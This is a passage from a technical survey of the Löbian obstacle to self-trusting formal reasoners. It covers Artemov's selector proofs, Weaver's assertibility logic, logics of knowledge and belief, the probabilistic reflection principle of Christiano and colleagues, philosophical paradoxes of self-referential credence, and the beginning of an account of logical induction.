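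Critics reply that the sentence is about the natural numbers, so it means exactly that PA has no proof of 0 = 1. In a non-standard model, every general statement of arithmetic also covers the extra elements, yet nobody concludes that Goldbach's conjecture is weaker than the formula that expresses it. On this view, Artemov's result is true but concerns a different claim, and the usual understanding of Gödel's theorem stands. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the construction to set theory and agrees that it does not challenge Gödel's theorem.

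Heck raised a more damaging objection to the formula "for every n, T proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". A weak arithmetic can prove this formula for any theory T that contains basic arithmetic, even an inconsistent one such as PA plus the axiom 0 = 1. If T is consistent, T proves each instance by calculation, and if T is inconsistent, it proves everything.

Artemov answered that he had discussed this formula only as an inadequate alternative to his proposal. Heck replied that Artemov's proof was still just an informal proof of the same thing. The 2024 paper accordingly describes a fake selector, which checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it does, the selector derives C(n) from the contradiction, and otherwise it proves C(n) by calculation. Artemov concedes that this selector satisfies the formal definition, but he rejects it as a proof of consistency because it would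 certify even a text that did prove 0 = 1. He says a genuine selector must come from an informal argument that is convincing in its own right.

He adds that his critics also rely on informal judgement when they decide that Gödel's formula expresses consistency and Rosser's does not. That is a fair reply in a debate between people, but it does not help a reasoner that has only formal proofs to go on, since both selectors meet the formal definition.

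*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory V exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then V is consistent". This conditional is trivial when V is T itself, so T has a selector proof of its own consistency, though the selectors the theorem provides may be fake. The theorem also explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), the theory that adds the consistency of PA as an axiom. If PA had one, PA + Con(PA) could prove its own consistency.

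Selector proofs add no theorems to PA. Goodstein's theorem has a selector proof, because PA proves that it can prove each case, but PA still cannot prove the theorem itself. A reasoner that inferred the general statement from a selector proof would be using uniform reflection. Artemov does not allow this step, which keeps the method safe but leaves the Löbian obstacle in place. A parent agent has to prove that every act its successor might choose is acceptable, and a selector only lets it prove each case separately. Artemov's claim that the result removes a logical barrier to self-verifying AI is therefore too strong for agents that have to approve successors.

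The technique behind the selector has a practical use. Let PAₖ be the theory with only the first k axioms of PA. For each fixed k, PA proves □_PAₖ φ → φ for every φ. If an agent learns that a theorem prover has proved φ from the first thousand axioms, the agent can accept φ without seeing the proof. But the agent must know a specific value of k. Every proof in PA uses only the first k axioms for some k, so accepting φ on that basis would again require the soundness schema.

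### Assertibility in place of truth

Weaver, whose challenge to Feferman concerned what a reasoner may accept, proposed in 2013 that an agent should affirm its theorems as assertible instead of true. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics this means a proof in the informal sense, which need not belong to any fixed formal system. We write ■φ for "φ is assertible", to keep it apart from □φ. The axioms are:

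- φ → ■φ (called capture);
- ■(φ → ψ) → (■φ → ■ψ);
- ■(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (■φ ∧ ■ψ), and the same for "or";
- ■∀n φ(n) ↔ ∀n ■φ(n);
- ∃n ■φ(n) → ■∃n φ(n).

Capture looks wrong if ■ means provability in PA, since some truths of arithmetic have no proof in PA. Weaver reads capture constructively, so that establishing φ means having a proof of φ, and anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one.

The logic omits the converse, ■φ → φ, because adopting it would mean endorsing every possible proof, including proofs that use ■φ → φ itself. It also omits excluded middle for sentences that contain ■, since proofs that depend on each other's validity may have no definite status.

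A sentence L such that L ↔ ¬■L shows why both omissions are necessary. If L holds, then ■L by capture, but also ¬■L, so we can conclude ¬L. With ■L → L, we could then infer ¬■L, which is equivalent to L, a contradiction. With excluded middle, we could consider the cases ■L and ¬■L separately, and both lead to ■⊥, the claim that a falsehood is assertible.

To build a self-affirming system from a theory S that contains PA, Weaver adds these axioms and one more, which states that all the other axioms are assertible. The resulting system, S■, proves

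for every sentence φ, □_S■ φ → ■φ.

The proof is the ordinary inductive argument for soundness. Every axiom, including the last, is assertible by capture. Modus ponens preserves assertibility, so every line of every proof is assertible. The box covers proofs in S■ itself, and the result is a single general sentence, whereas a soundness schema would need infinitely many.

The system proves ■Con(S■), that its own consistency is assertible. Like PA, it can show that for every n it proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Each of these statements is therefore assertible, and by the axiom for "every" so is their generalisation. Weaver's system takes the step that Artemov avoids, from a series of statements to a general one, but only inside ■. It cannot remove the ■ to conclude that it is consistent.

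This makes no practical difference to an agent that follows what Weaver calls the box rule: whenever φ permits an act, ■φ permits it too. The rule handles each of his cases in which an agent cannot act on what it seems to know:

- If a theorem prover displays φ, the agent knows □φ and therefore ■φ. The same holds if the agent knows that an astronomically long proof of φ exists.
- If the agent knows that it can prove φ(n) for every n, each φ(n) is assertible, and so is "φ(n) for every n".
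- If the agent has proved "φ, or φ is provable", both possibilities imply ■φ.

The simpler rule that □φ permits whatever φ permits covers only the first of these cases. The box rule also avoids the false conclusions that come from deleting provability symbols, because the agent has no axiom for moving ■ outside an implication.

Weaver proves that if S is sound, S■ never proves a false arithmetical sentence prefixed by one or more ■s. The box rule is therefore safe for arithmetical conditions, but only a designer who already trusts S can know this. The agent itself cannot prove of any sentence that it is not assertible, because all its axioms remain true if ■ applies to every sentence. If S is the unsound theory U, the system proves ■⊥, and the box rule then permits every act.

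The box rule alone does not let an agent approve a successor, so Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, and so on, with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for every i. Agent i may perform an act if it proves that the act leads to ■■…■(the goal is achieved), with κᵢ copies of ■. When the second agent proves this for κ₂, the first agent knows that the result is assertible, which adds one ■ and gives the κ₁ copies it needs. All the agents reason in the same theory, and the chain of successors can continue indefinitely.

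The difficulty is that no natural number can be the constant κ₁, because it would have to be larger than every other natural number. The axioms are still consistent, since any contradiction would use only finitely many of them. But the safety theorem covers only ordinary numbers of ■'s, and outside that range the procrastination paradox returns. Suppose each agent may leave a button for later agents to press if it proves ■■…■(some later agent presses it), with its own number of ■'s. The next agent will either press the button or have a proof of the same kind, and in both cases the current agent gets the proof it needs. Every agent therefore waits, and none ever presses the button. Weaver describes the solution as non-standard and doubts that a standard one exists.

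Giving up excluded middle can also allow a system to define truth for its own language. *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) presents an arithmetic in which a general statement counts as true only if the system's own search finds a proof of it, and as false only if the system refutes a particular case. Some statements are neither. Unlike Willard's systems, this one proves that sums and products always exist. *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) defines a truth predicate for the whole language inside the system, which no consistent classical arithmetic can have.

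The proof assistant Isabelle has checked the consistency of Ford's system, but only from outside it. According to Artemov, Ford derives the consistency sentence only after adding a rule that strengthens the original system, much as T+1 strengthens T. The reasoner also can't always use the common argument of assuming φ, deriving ψ and concluding "if φ, then ψ", because it fails when φ has no truth value.

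### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and game theorists usually describe agents with modal logics, which treat "the agent knows that" and "the agent believes that" as basic operators. Ahrenbach shows that the most common of these logics become inconsistent if they allow the kind of self-referential sentence that Löb's proof uses.

S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, written Kφ → φ, and that when an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know it. Together these imply that an agent that knows φ also knows that it knows φ, which is condition 3. S5 also satisfies the other two conditions, so Kφ → φ is a self-trust axiom, and by Löb's theorem the agent knows every sentence. KD45, a logic of belief, lacks this axiom but assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, written B⊥ → ⊥. Löb's theorem then implies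 that the agent believes ⊥.

A defender of these logics could exclude self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach objects that game theory already uses them to define common knowledge, as in "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". But S5 remains consistent with sentences of that form because, unlike Löb's sentence, they do not mention themselves under a negation or in an "if" clause. A better objection is that any agent capable of ordinary arithmetic can construct Löb's sentence.

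Ahrenbach proposes two logics that he calls Löb-safe. Both drop the assumption that an agent knows what it knows and believes that it believes it. They keep the other two derivability conditions, the truth of knowledge, the consistency of belief and the principle that knowledge implies belief. They differ in how they connect belief with knowledge:

- **Reasonable belief:** an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ.
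- **Supported belief:** an agent that believes φ does not know that it fails to know φ.

Löb's proof fails without condition 3, but Montague's argument does not need it. Let λ be "the agent does not know λ". Both logics have Kλ → λ, and both let us infer Kφ from a proof of φ, so they prove λ and then Kλ, which contradicts λ. The logics are consistent as long as they exclude such sentences, but so is S5.

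The rules for belief are consistent on their own. They require an agent to believe every theorem, believe the consequences of its beliefs and never believe a contradiction. Feferman's □_F satisfies all three in PA, even for self-referential sentences. An agent with this kind of belief can prove that its beliefs are consistent, but it may believe φ without believing that it believes φ. It also cannot prove Bφ → φ for every φ, by Montague's argument.

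### Acting without the proof

The systems differ in whether they allow an agent to act as if φ were true when it knows only that a proof of φ exists.

| System | What it proves about itself | May the agent act on "a proof of φ exists"? |
|---|---|---|
| Willard's arithmetics | The chosen method derives no contradiction from these axioms. | Not in general, even if φ is Π₁ |
| Rosser's provability | No proof of 0 = 1 comes before every refutation of it. | No |
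| Feferman's list | The modified list of axioms leads to no contradiction. | If φ is Π₁ and the proof uses the modified list |
| Artemov's selector | For every n, s(n) proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. | If the agent knows a fixed finite set of axioms that the proof uses |
| Weaver's S■ | Every theorem is assertible. | Yes, by the box rule, without concluding φ |
| Ahrenbach's rules for belief, without those for knowledge | The agent believes no contradiction. | No |

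A designer could change these answers by giving any of the systems that extend PA the rule that □φ permits whatever φ permits, but the agent could not prove that the rule is safe. Weaver's agent cannot prove that the box rule is safe either, although it can justify more of its acts.

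## Replacing certainty with probability

A reasoner with degrees of belief can be fairly confident that its conclusions are true without being certain. Christiano asked whether such a reasoner could be 99% confident of its own correctness, and in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* he made the question precise with the idea of calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. For a reasoner, take any statement A and any probability p, and compare two claims:

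- S₁: the reasoner believes A with probability p.
- S₂: the reasoner believes A with probability p, and A is true.

The reasoner believes itself well calibrated about A if, for every p, the probability it gives S₂ is exactly p times the probability it gives S₁. When p is 1, both claims must have the same probability, so the reasoner is certain that if it believes A with probability 1, then A is true. This is a self-trust axiom with "believed with probability 1" in place of "provable". To express 99% confidence, Christiano let the probability of S₂ lie anywhere between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01 times the probability of S₁.

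The problem remains even with this margin. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "the reasoner does not believe λ with probability 1", and let p be 1. S₂ requires λ to be both true and believed with probability 1, which is impossible, so S₂ has probability 0. Since S₂ must be at least 0.99 times as probable as S₁, S₁ also has probability 0. The reasoner is therefore certain that it does not believe λ with probability 1. This is equivalent to λ, so the reasoner believes λ with probability 1. It is certain of something false about its own beliefs, and it will contradict itself as soon as it learns what they are.

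Christiano suggested in the discussion that never believing anything with probability 1 might be enough. But the usual laws of probability require probability 1 for logical truths. The theory he developed with three colleagues in 2013 keeps those laws and instead allows the reasoner a margin of error about what its own probabilities are.

### Where Löb's proof loses strength

Let □φ now mean that the reasoner gives φ a probability of at least 0.99. The second derivability condition then fails. If φ → ψ and φ each have probability 0.99, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 0.02, so the probability of ψ may be as low as 0.98. For example, in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 loses" has probability 0.99, and so does "if ticket 1 loses, tickets 1 and 2 both lose". But "tickets 1 and 2 both lose" has probability 0.98.

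In Löb's proof, the loss occurs at line 4, which combines □L → φ with □L to obtain φ. But suppose that whenever the reasoner gives L a probability of at least 0.99, it is certain that it does so. Then □L has probability 1, so the combination loses nothing and φ gets at least 0.99. The rest of the proof goes through as before. A reasoner with perfect knowledge of its own probabilities therefore gains nothing by lowering its standard from certainty to 99%.

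Stuart Armstrong worked out in 2013 how much self-knowledge the proof needs. Write □ₐφ for "φ has probability at least 1 − a". A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would state that for any a below 1, if a system proves □ₐφ → φ, then it proves φ. Armstrong tried to derive this from three assumptions, which correspond to the derivability conditions:

1. If the system proves φ, it proves □ₐφ for every a above 0.
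2. It proves □ₐ(φ → ψ) → (□_b φ → □_{a+b} ψ), so the chances of error add up.
3. It proves □ₐφ → □_c □_{a+b} φ for all b and c above 0. If it gives φ at least 0.99, it is almost certain that it gives φ at least 0.98999, for example.

Suppose the reasoner trusts itself about φ at 0.98, and let L be equivalent to "if L has probability at least 0.99, then φ". The difference between 0.98 and 0.99 leaves room for the small losses from condition 2. The reasoner can then prove "if L has probability at least 0.99001, then φ", and it can do the same for any other number above 0.99. To conclude L, it would have to prove this for 0.99 itself, which it can't do because condition 3 always allows for a small error. Without this allowance, the proof succeeds.

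Armstrong also showed that the theorem is false for any consistent system that satisfies condition 1 and knows that the probabilities of φ and ¬φ sum to 1. Such a system proves 0 ≠ 1, so it proves that 0 ≠ 1 has probability at least 0.99 and that 0 = 1 has probability at most 0.01. Since this rules out the "if" part of "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.5, then 0 = 1", the system can prove that whole statement. By the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1. The assumption to reject is therefore exact self-knowledge, because the other two follow from ordinary rules for probability.

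This reasoner can prove that it does not assign a high probability to a contradiction, whereas PA cannot prove that it does not prove one. But this guarantee comes from the rule that probabilities sum to 1 and does not show that the reasoner's axioms are consistent. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* also points out that, without Löb's theorem, arguments for cooperation like the one about FairBot no longer carry over directly to agents with probabilistic beliefs.

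### Why certainty brings the collapse back

When the premises have probability 1, both the losses and the protection disappear. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) study a theory that adds to arithmetic a symbol for probability, the usual laws of probability, and the rule that everything the theory proves has probability 1. The symbol can apply to sentences that themselves mention probability.

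They prove that no consistent extension S of this theory can prove the general statement "whatever S proves has probability 1", even though the rule makes it true. S proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0. If S also proved the instance "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 has probability 1", it would prove that S does not prove 0 = 1, and therefore that S is consistent.

Replacing "probability 1" with "probability at least 1%" does not help, because S proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0. But the reasoner may give the consistency of S a probability of 99%, because the laws of probability let it choose a probability for any sentence that S neither proves nor refutes. It may even be certain of every instance of the soundness schema for S. Its certainties then include sentences that S does not prove, much as T₁ goes beyond T, and the schema does not cover these additions.

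Certainty about one's own certainty causes trouble too. Suppose we add the axiom that if φ has probability 1, then "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1. Cieśliński and colleagues derive a contradiction using λ:

1. The theory proves that if λ has probability 1, then λ is false. By the rule, this conditional has probability 1.
2. Suppose that λ has probability 1. By the new axiom, "λ has probability 1" also has probability 1, and so does ¬λ. This is impossible, so λ does not have probability 1.
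3. This is equivalent to λ, so the theory has proved λ. By the rule, λ has probability 1, which contradicts line 2.

The converse axiom, which says that if the reasoner is certain that it is certain of φ, then it is certain of φ, is consistent with their theory. They left open whether some consistent S can prove that φ has probability 1 given that S proves φ, whenever "S proves φ" has positive probability. Such a theorem would come close to the soundness schema.

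### The probabilistic reflection principle

In 2013 MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* announced a theory by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász that gives a reasoner nearly exact knowledge of its own probabilities. Christiano had brought the idea to a one-week workshop, where the four spent most of their time proving that successive versions of it could not work.

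The theory assigns a number P(φ) to every sentence φ. An assignment is coherent if it comes from assigning weights to the ways the world could be, given the axioms of T, and letting P(φ) be the total weight of those in which φ is true. Theorems of T then have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and P(φ) always equals P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ). The language also has a symbol for the reasoner's own assignment, which I'll also write as P.

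Coherence does not make the reasoner right about itself. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* points out, a coherent reasoner could give φ probability 1 and yet be certain that it does not. We might therefore require, for all fractions a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

No coherent assignment satisfies this requirement, again because of λ, which is equivalent to P(λ) < 1. If P(λ) < 1, the requirement makes the reasoner certain that P(λ) < 1, and therefore certain of λ, so P(λ) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(λ) = 1, the reasoner is certain of λ, and therefore certain that P(λ) < 1. The requirement then implies that P(λ) < 1, which is also a contradiction.

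Christiano and colleagues keep only one direction, which is the probabilistic reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The reasoner is certain that each of its probabilities lies within any open interval that contains it, however narrow. For example, if P(φ) is 0.7, the reasoner is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.69999 and 0.70001, but it may be unsure whether P(φ) is exactly 0.7. A weaker form of the converse follows: if the reasoner gives any positive probability to a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, then P(φ) does lie in that range.

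In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call it G, so that G is equivalent to P(G) < 0.3. We can work out which values are possible:

| If P(G) is | the reasoner is certain that | so P(G) has to be |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | P(G) < 0.3, and so G is true | 1 |
| above 0.3 | P(G) > 0.3, and so G is false | 0 |
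| exactly 0.3 | P(G) is as close to 0.3 as one likes | any number from 0 to 1 |

Only the last row is consistent, so P(G) is 0.3. The reasoner is certain that P(G) is between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but it gives probability 0.3 to the claim that P(G) is slightly below 0.3. With exact self-knowledge, it would know that P(G) is not below 0.3, so it would have to give G probability 0.

### Why such an assignment exists

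The table gives the answer for G alone. To cover all sentences at once, the proof uses a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani about functions that map each point to a set of points.

For each coherent assignment P, let f(P) be the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". An assignment in f(P) describes P correctly but may differ from P. The proof has to show that some P belongs to its own f(P), because such a P describes itself correctly.

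The coherent assignments form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also coherent. The set is also compact, so any sequence of coherent assignments has some coherent assignment that it keeps coming close to. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees a P in f(P) if f has three properties:

- f(P) is never empty. T contains no axioms about the symbol P, so we can let the symbol stand for any assignment we choose. We take a possible world in which everything on the list is true and give probability 1 to whatever is true in it.
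- f(P) is convex. If two assignments are certain of the list, so is any average of them.
- f has a closed graph. This means that if assignments P₁, P₂, … approach P, and members of f(P₁), f(P₂), … approach Q, then Q belongs to f(P).

The third property explains why the principle uses open intervals. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) for all large enough n. The corresponding members of f assign probability 1 to this, and therefore so does Q. By contrast, a statement such as "P(φ) is at least 0.3" can be true of P but false of every Pₙ, if the values Pₙ(φ) approach 0.3 from below.

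The proof shows that a suitable assignment exists, but not how to find one. When he announced the result, Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain open until somebody had a computable version and could show step by step how a self-modifying agent would use it.

### No program can compute the probabilities

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* explains why no coherent assignment over PA can be computable, whether or not it is reflective. If a program could calculate P(φ) to any accuracy, it could run on each sentence until it had excluded either 0 or 1, and so sort every sentence as "not refutable" or "not provable". But there is a sentence equivalent to "the program sorts this sentence as not provable". PA can verify how the program sorts it. If the program sorts it as not provable, PA can therefore prove it, and if the program sorts it as not refutable, PA can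 refute it, so the program is wrong in both cases.

*Is logic epistemically appropriate?* adds that a computable assignment is not even close to coherent, because it gives the consistent outcomes a total probability of zero. A practical reasoner therefore has to tolerate some incoherence, as the Garrabrant inductor does while it improves its probabilities over time.

A coherent and reflective probability assignment becomes possible if the designer allows an oracle for the halting problem. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* explicitly defines one under which the reasoner is right about itself. An ordinary program can approximate each probability with guesses that converge to it, though we can't tell how close the current guess is.

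The construction works by making the assignment unpredictable to T. It first searches for a proof in T that some finite pattern of probabilities will not occur, and if it finds one, it outputs that pattern. A consistent T therefore cannot prove anything about the assignment's values, not even that they obey the laws of probability. This is a serious drawback for a parent that wants to prove something about a successor with such beliefs. A commenter thought it mattered little, because an agent could learn about its probabilities by observing them.

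### Infinitesimal errors

The reflection principle also leads the reasoner to the odd belief that P(λ) falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. We saw that P(λ) cannot be below 1, so the reasoner is certain of λ, which is equivalent to P(λ) < 1. By the principle, it is also certain that P(λ) is above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this argument to prove that a reflective reasoner gives probability 0 to the claim that the standard natural numbers are the only numbers. If P(λ) is below 1, then some number n satisfies P(λ) < 1 − 1/n. The reasoner is certain that such an n exists, but for each particular n, it is certain that n does not satisfy the inequality.

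Usually we want the probability that some number has property φ to be the limit of the probabilities that 0 has it, that 0 or 1 has it, and so on. This is called the Gaifman condition. For the reasoner, every probability in that sequence is 0, yet the probability that some number has φ is 1. PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" has the same defect.

A designer cannot simply impose the Gaifman condition. The condition would force the reasoner to give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1, so any arithmetical formula defining its probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses this argument to show that such probability assignments have no arithmetical definition.

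### The reasoner disbelieves its own principle

So far, we have stated the reflection principle about the reasoner. For self-trust, we want the reasoner to believe it too. Let θ be the statement "P is coherent, and for all φ, a and b, P satisfies the reflection principle."

Suppose that θ is true and that P(λ) is below 1. By the principle, the reasoner is certain that P(λ) is below 1. That statement is λ itself, so P(λ) is 1, which contradicts the assumption. So θ implies that P(λ) is 1 and that λ is false. But a reflective reasoner is certain of λ, so it must give θ probability 0.

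*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that no coherent, reflective assignment can give θ a positive probability. Such a reasoner satisfies the reflection principle but is certain that the principle fails for it somewhere. Some reflective assignments are, however, certain of their own coherence. The result ended one line of research into increasing self-trust by starting with a small probability for θ and repeatedly conditioning on it.

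In the discussion of this result, one participant suggested allowing a fixed small error in the principle. For any single sentence, the weakened principle follows from the original one. The reasoner would still have to believe the weakened principle for all sentences together. Other participants expected a more complicated version of λ to rule this out for small enough errors, but they had not checked the argument in detail.

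A principle about averages works better. If the reasoner's expected value for a quantity X is 0.3, the principle requires it to expect, on average, that its own expected value for X is 0.3. It may be unsure whether that expected value is 0.2 or 0.4, as long as the possibilities average to 0.3. A version of the fixed-point proof yields a reasoner that satisfies this requirement and is certain that it does, though it may be quite wrong about any one of its probabilities.

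### Knowing one's probabilities and being right

A reasoner may know its own probabilities and still be badly wrong about the world. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the claim that PA is inconsistent. It can satisfy the reflection principle by being certain that this probability lies between 0.89 and 0.91. The principle does not require it to have evidence for the claim.

This reasoner would also pass most of Christiano's test of calibration. Asked how likely PA is to be inconsistent, given that the reasoner's probability for this lies between 0.89 and 0.91, it answers 0.9, because the condition gives it no new information. The answer is trivial because it concerns the reasoner's current beliefs. An agent that wants to rely on a later version of itself needs to know whether evidence and further thought will improve that version's probabilities, which requires a separate principle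 about future beliefs.

The reflection principle also does not guarantee sensible choices. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described a choice between two acts, using a sentence G′ that is equivalent to P(G′) < 0.1. The first act pays 10 if G′ is false and nothing if it is true, while the second always pays 5. P(G′) is 0.1, so G′ is false and the first act would pay 10. But a reflective agent can consistently choose the second. It gives the first act probability 0, and the principle does not restrict what the agent expects from an act it will not perform. It may believe that G′ would probably be true if it chose the first act, and so expect less than 5 from it.

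The procrastination paradox shows the same gap between self-knowledge and accuracy. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that get their probabilities from an oracle based on Christiano's theory. As before, each agent can press a button or leave it to the next. If an agent were less than certain that the button would get pressed, it would prefer pressing to waiting, and so would press. It would then be certain, so every agent must already be certain. Pressing and waiting therefore look equally good, and all the agents may wait forever. Christiano's original theory also fails this test, though the proof is somewhat different. The agents' mistake is a failure of the Gaifman condition, since they are certain that some agent will press the button although none ever does.

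### Whether rational beliefs must be coherent

Philosophers arrived at similar sentences by asking whether a rational person's credences, or degrees of belief, must obey the laws of probability. The view that they must is called probabilism. In 2013 Michael Caie used a self-referential sentence to argue against it. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, gives the sentence as

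π: the probability of π is less than 1/2.

Suppose a person knows exactly what her credences are, and let π be the sentence "My credence in π is below 1/2." If her credence in π is below 1/2, she is certain that π is true, so her credence should be 1. If her credence is 1/2 or more, she is certain that π is false, so it should be 0. She must give up either coherence or exact self-knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give up exact self-knowledge, while Caie argued that the mistake might be to require coherence.

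One defence of coherence is that it makes credences more accurate, but incoherent credences in π and its negation can be more accurate than any coherent ones. We can measure inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each credence and the truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false, and adding the squares. A coherent person does best by giving π and its negation 1/2 each. Then π is false, and her inaccuracy is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Someone who gives π 1/2 and its negation 1 is incoherent, because the two credences add up to 1.5, but her inaccuracy is only 1/4.

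A second defence is that incoherent people accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but coherent people also accept bets on π that guarantee a loss. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if π is true. A person whose credence in π is 0.3 would sell the ticket for 30 cents and lose 70 cents, because π is true when her credence is 0.3. If her credence were 0.7, she would buy the ticket for 70 cents and lose all of it, because π would be false.

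A third defence comes from Bas van Fraassen, who held that people are irrational if they can tell in advance that their credences could not match the actual frequency of truths. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains that van Fraassen derived the laws of probability from this principle, and that Caie used a sentence about the credence of someone called Annie to derive unwelcome results from it.

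Campbell-Moore (2016) defends coherence against the betting argument by suggesting, in *Self-referential probability*, that an agent should not bet with his credences in such a case. This seems right, because a betting price normally reflects how likely an event is, whereas here the credence itself determines who wins. The accuracy argument is harder to dismiss this way because it doesn't involve a bet.

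One could also exclude sentences like π from the language, but Campbell-Moore objects that people can produce them by accident. Suppose a candidate, Smith, says he gives little credence to anything the next Prime Minister says that day. If Smith wins, he has made a claim about his credence in that very claim. The restricted language also could not express ordinary generalisations, such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure about something."

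### Giving some sentences a range

Campbell-Moore instead allows a sentence to have a range of probabilities, adapting a theory of truth that Saul Kripke published in 1975. Kripke's method first decides the sentences that don't mention truth, then those that mention only the truth of sentences already decided, and so on until nothing changes. Some sentences, such as the liar sentence, remain undecided.

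Campbell-Moore's version does the same for probability. If a coin has an even chance of landing heads, the method first gives "the coin lands heads" probability 1/2 and can then decide "the probability of heads is at least 0.4". It never decides π, because that would first require settling whether π's probability is below 1/2. The probability of a sentence like this remains a range, which may extend from 0 to 1. *Paradox and Belief* (Caie 2011) had already presented a similar method, but Campbell-Moore's covers more general cases.

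She then restates the principle of self-knowledge with a truth predicate. If it is *true* that φ has probability at least a, then "φ has probability at least a" has probability 1. This is consistent because the condition does not hold for undecided sentences such as π. Her theory can also satisfy a suitable version of the Gaifman condition, which rules out being certain that some number has a property while also being certain of each number that it does not.

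Despite these advantages, Campbell-Moore's theory has two drawbacks for a formal reasoner. The reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues gives every sentence a single probability, which an agent can use to compare acts, but Campbell-Moore's theory may place a sentence's probability only somewhere between 0 and 1. Her complete set of axioms also needs a rule that infers a general statement from infinitely many premises, one for each number, and no computer can check such a proof. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues for a related conclusion, that a rational person should suspend judgment on a sentence like π.

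### A paradox for deferring to rational credence

Christiano's definition of calibration closely resembles a principle that philosophers call Rational Reflection. Let Cr be the credences that an ideally rational person would have. The principle is

Cr(A | Cr(A) = r) = r.

In words, if you learn that the rational credence in A is r, your credence in A should be r. Adam Elga pointed out that learning this fact may itself be evidence about A, so the rational credence may change as a result. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, avoids this objection by using only a weak consequence of the principle:

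Cr(A and Cr(A) = 0) = 0.

It would be odd to give any credence to "A is true, and the rational credence in A is 0". But let K be a sentence equivalent to Cr(K) = 0. Schechter argues as follows:

1. By the principle, the credence in "K and Cr(K) = 0" is 0.
2. Since K is equivalent to Cr(K) = 0, this conjunction is equivalent to K. So Cr(K) is 0.
3. This is equivalent to K, so we have proved K.
4. A sentence that we have proved should not have credence 0, which contradicts line 2.

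Caie's argument requires that a person can tell perfectly whether her credence is above or below 1/2. Schechter's argument uses only simple facts about "and" and the idea that proved sentences deserve some credence. Schechter thinks rejecting the weak principle may be the best response, but that doing so would practically end the search for an acceptable principle of rational reflection.

A reasoner that follows the probabilistic reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues responds differently. It must give K probability 0, because any positive probability would make it certain that P(K) is positive, and so that K is false. It therefore satisfies Schechter's weak principle for K, and for every other sentence. The argument fails at line 4, which assumes that the reasoner may use the weak principle in its proofs. This reasoner is certain that P(K) is positive but infinitesimal, so if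 it is certain of its own coherence, it must regard the principle as false for K. Schechter finds it natural to allow the principle in proofs, because its defenders treat it as something like a conceptual truth, but a formal reasoner can obey the principle only if it does not adopt it as an axiom.

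## Trusting one's future beliefs and decisions

A reasoner that postpones a mathematical question needs grounds to expect that further thought will improve its probabilities. A coherent reasoner's probabilities cannot improve this way, because it is certain of every theorem from the start.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner called a logical inductor, also known as a Garrabrant inductor, that becomes coherent only in the limit. A program can compute the inductor's probabilities for any given day, and the inductor learns to trust the probabilities it will have later.

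### Probabilities as prices

Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 0.75. Meanwhile, a theorem prover works through the proofs in T and lists what it has proved so far. Traders are programs that take the prices as input and place orders. A trader's computing time may grow from day to day, but on day n it must stay below some fixed polynomial in n.

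A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day makes 50 cents a day once the prover has published the theorem. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone, and shares in φ and ψ cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

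A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one for any theory T. Their program simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget, and looks for prices at which the traders' combined orders can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist if each trader's orders vary continuously with the prices.

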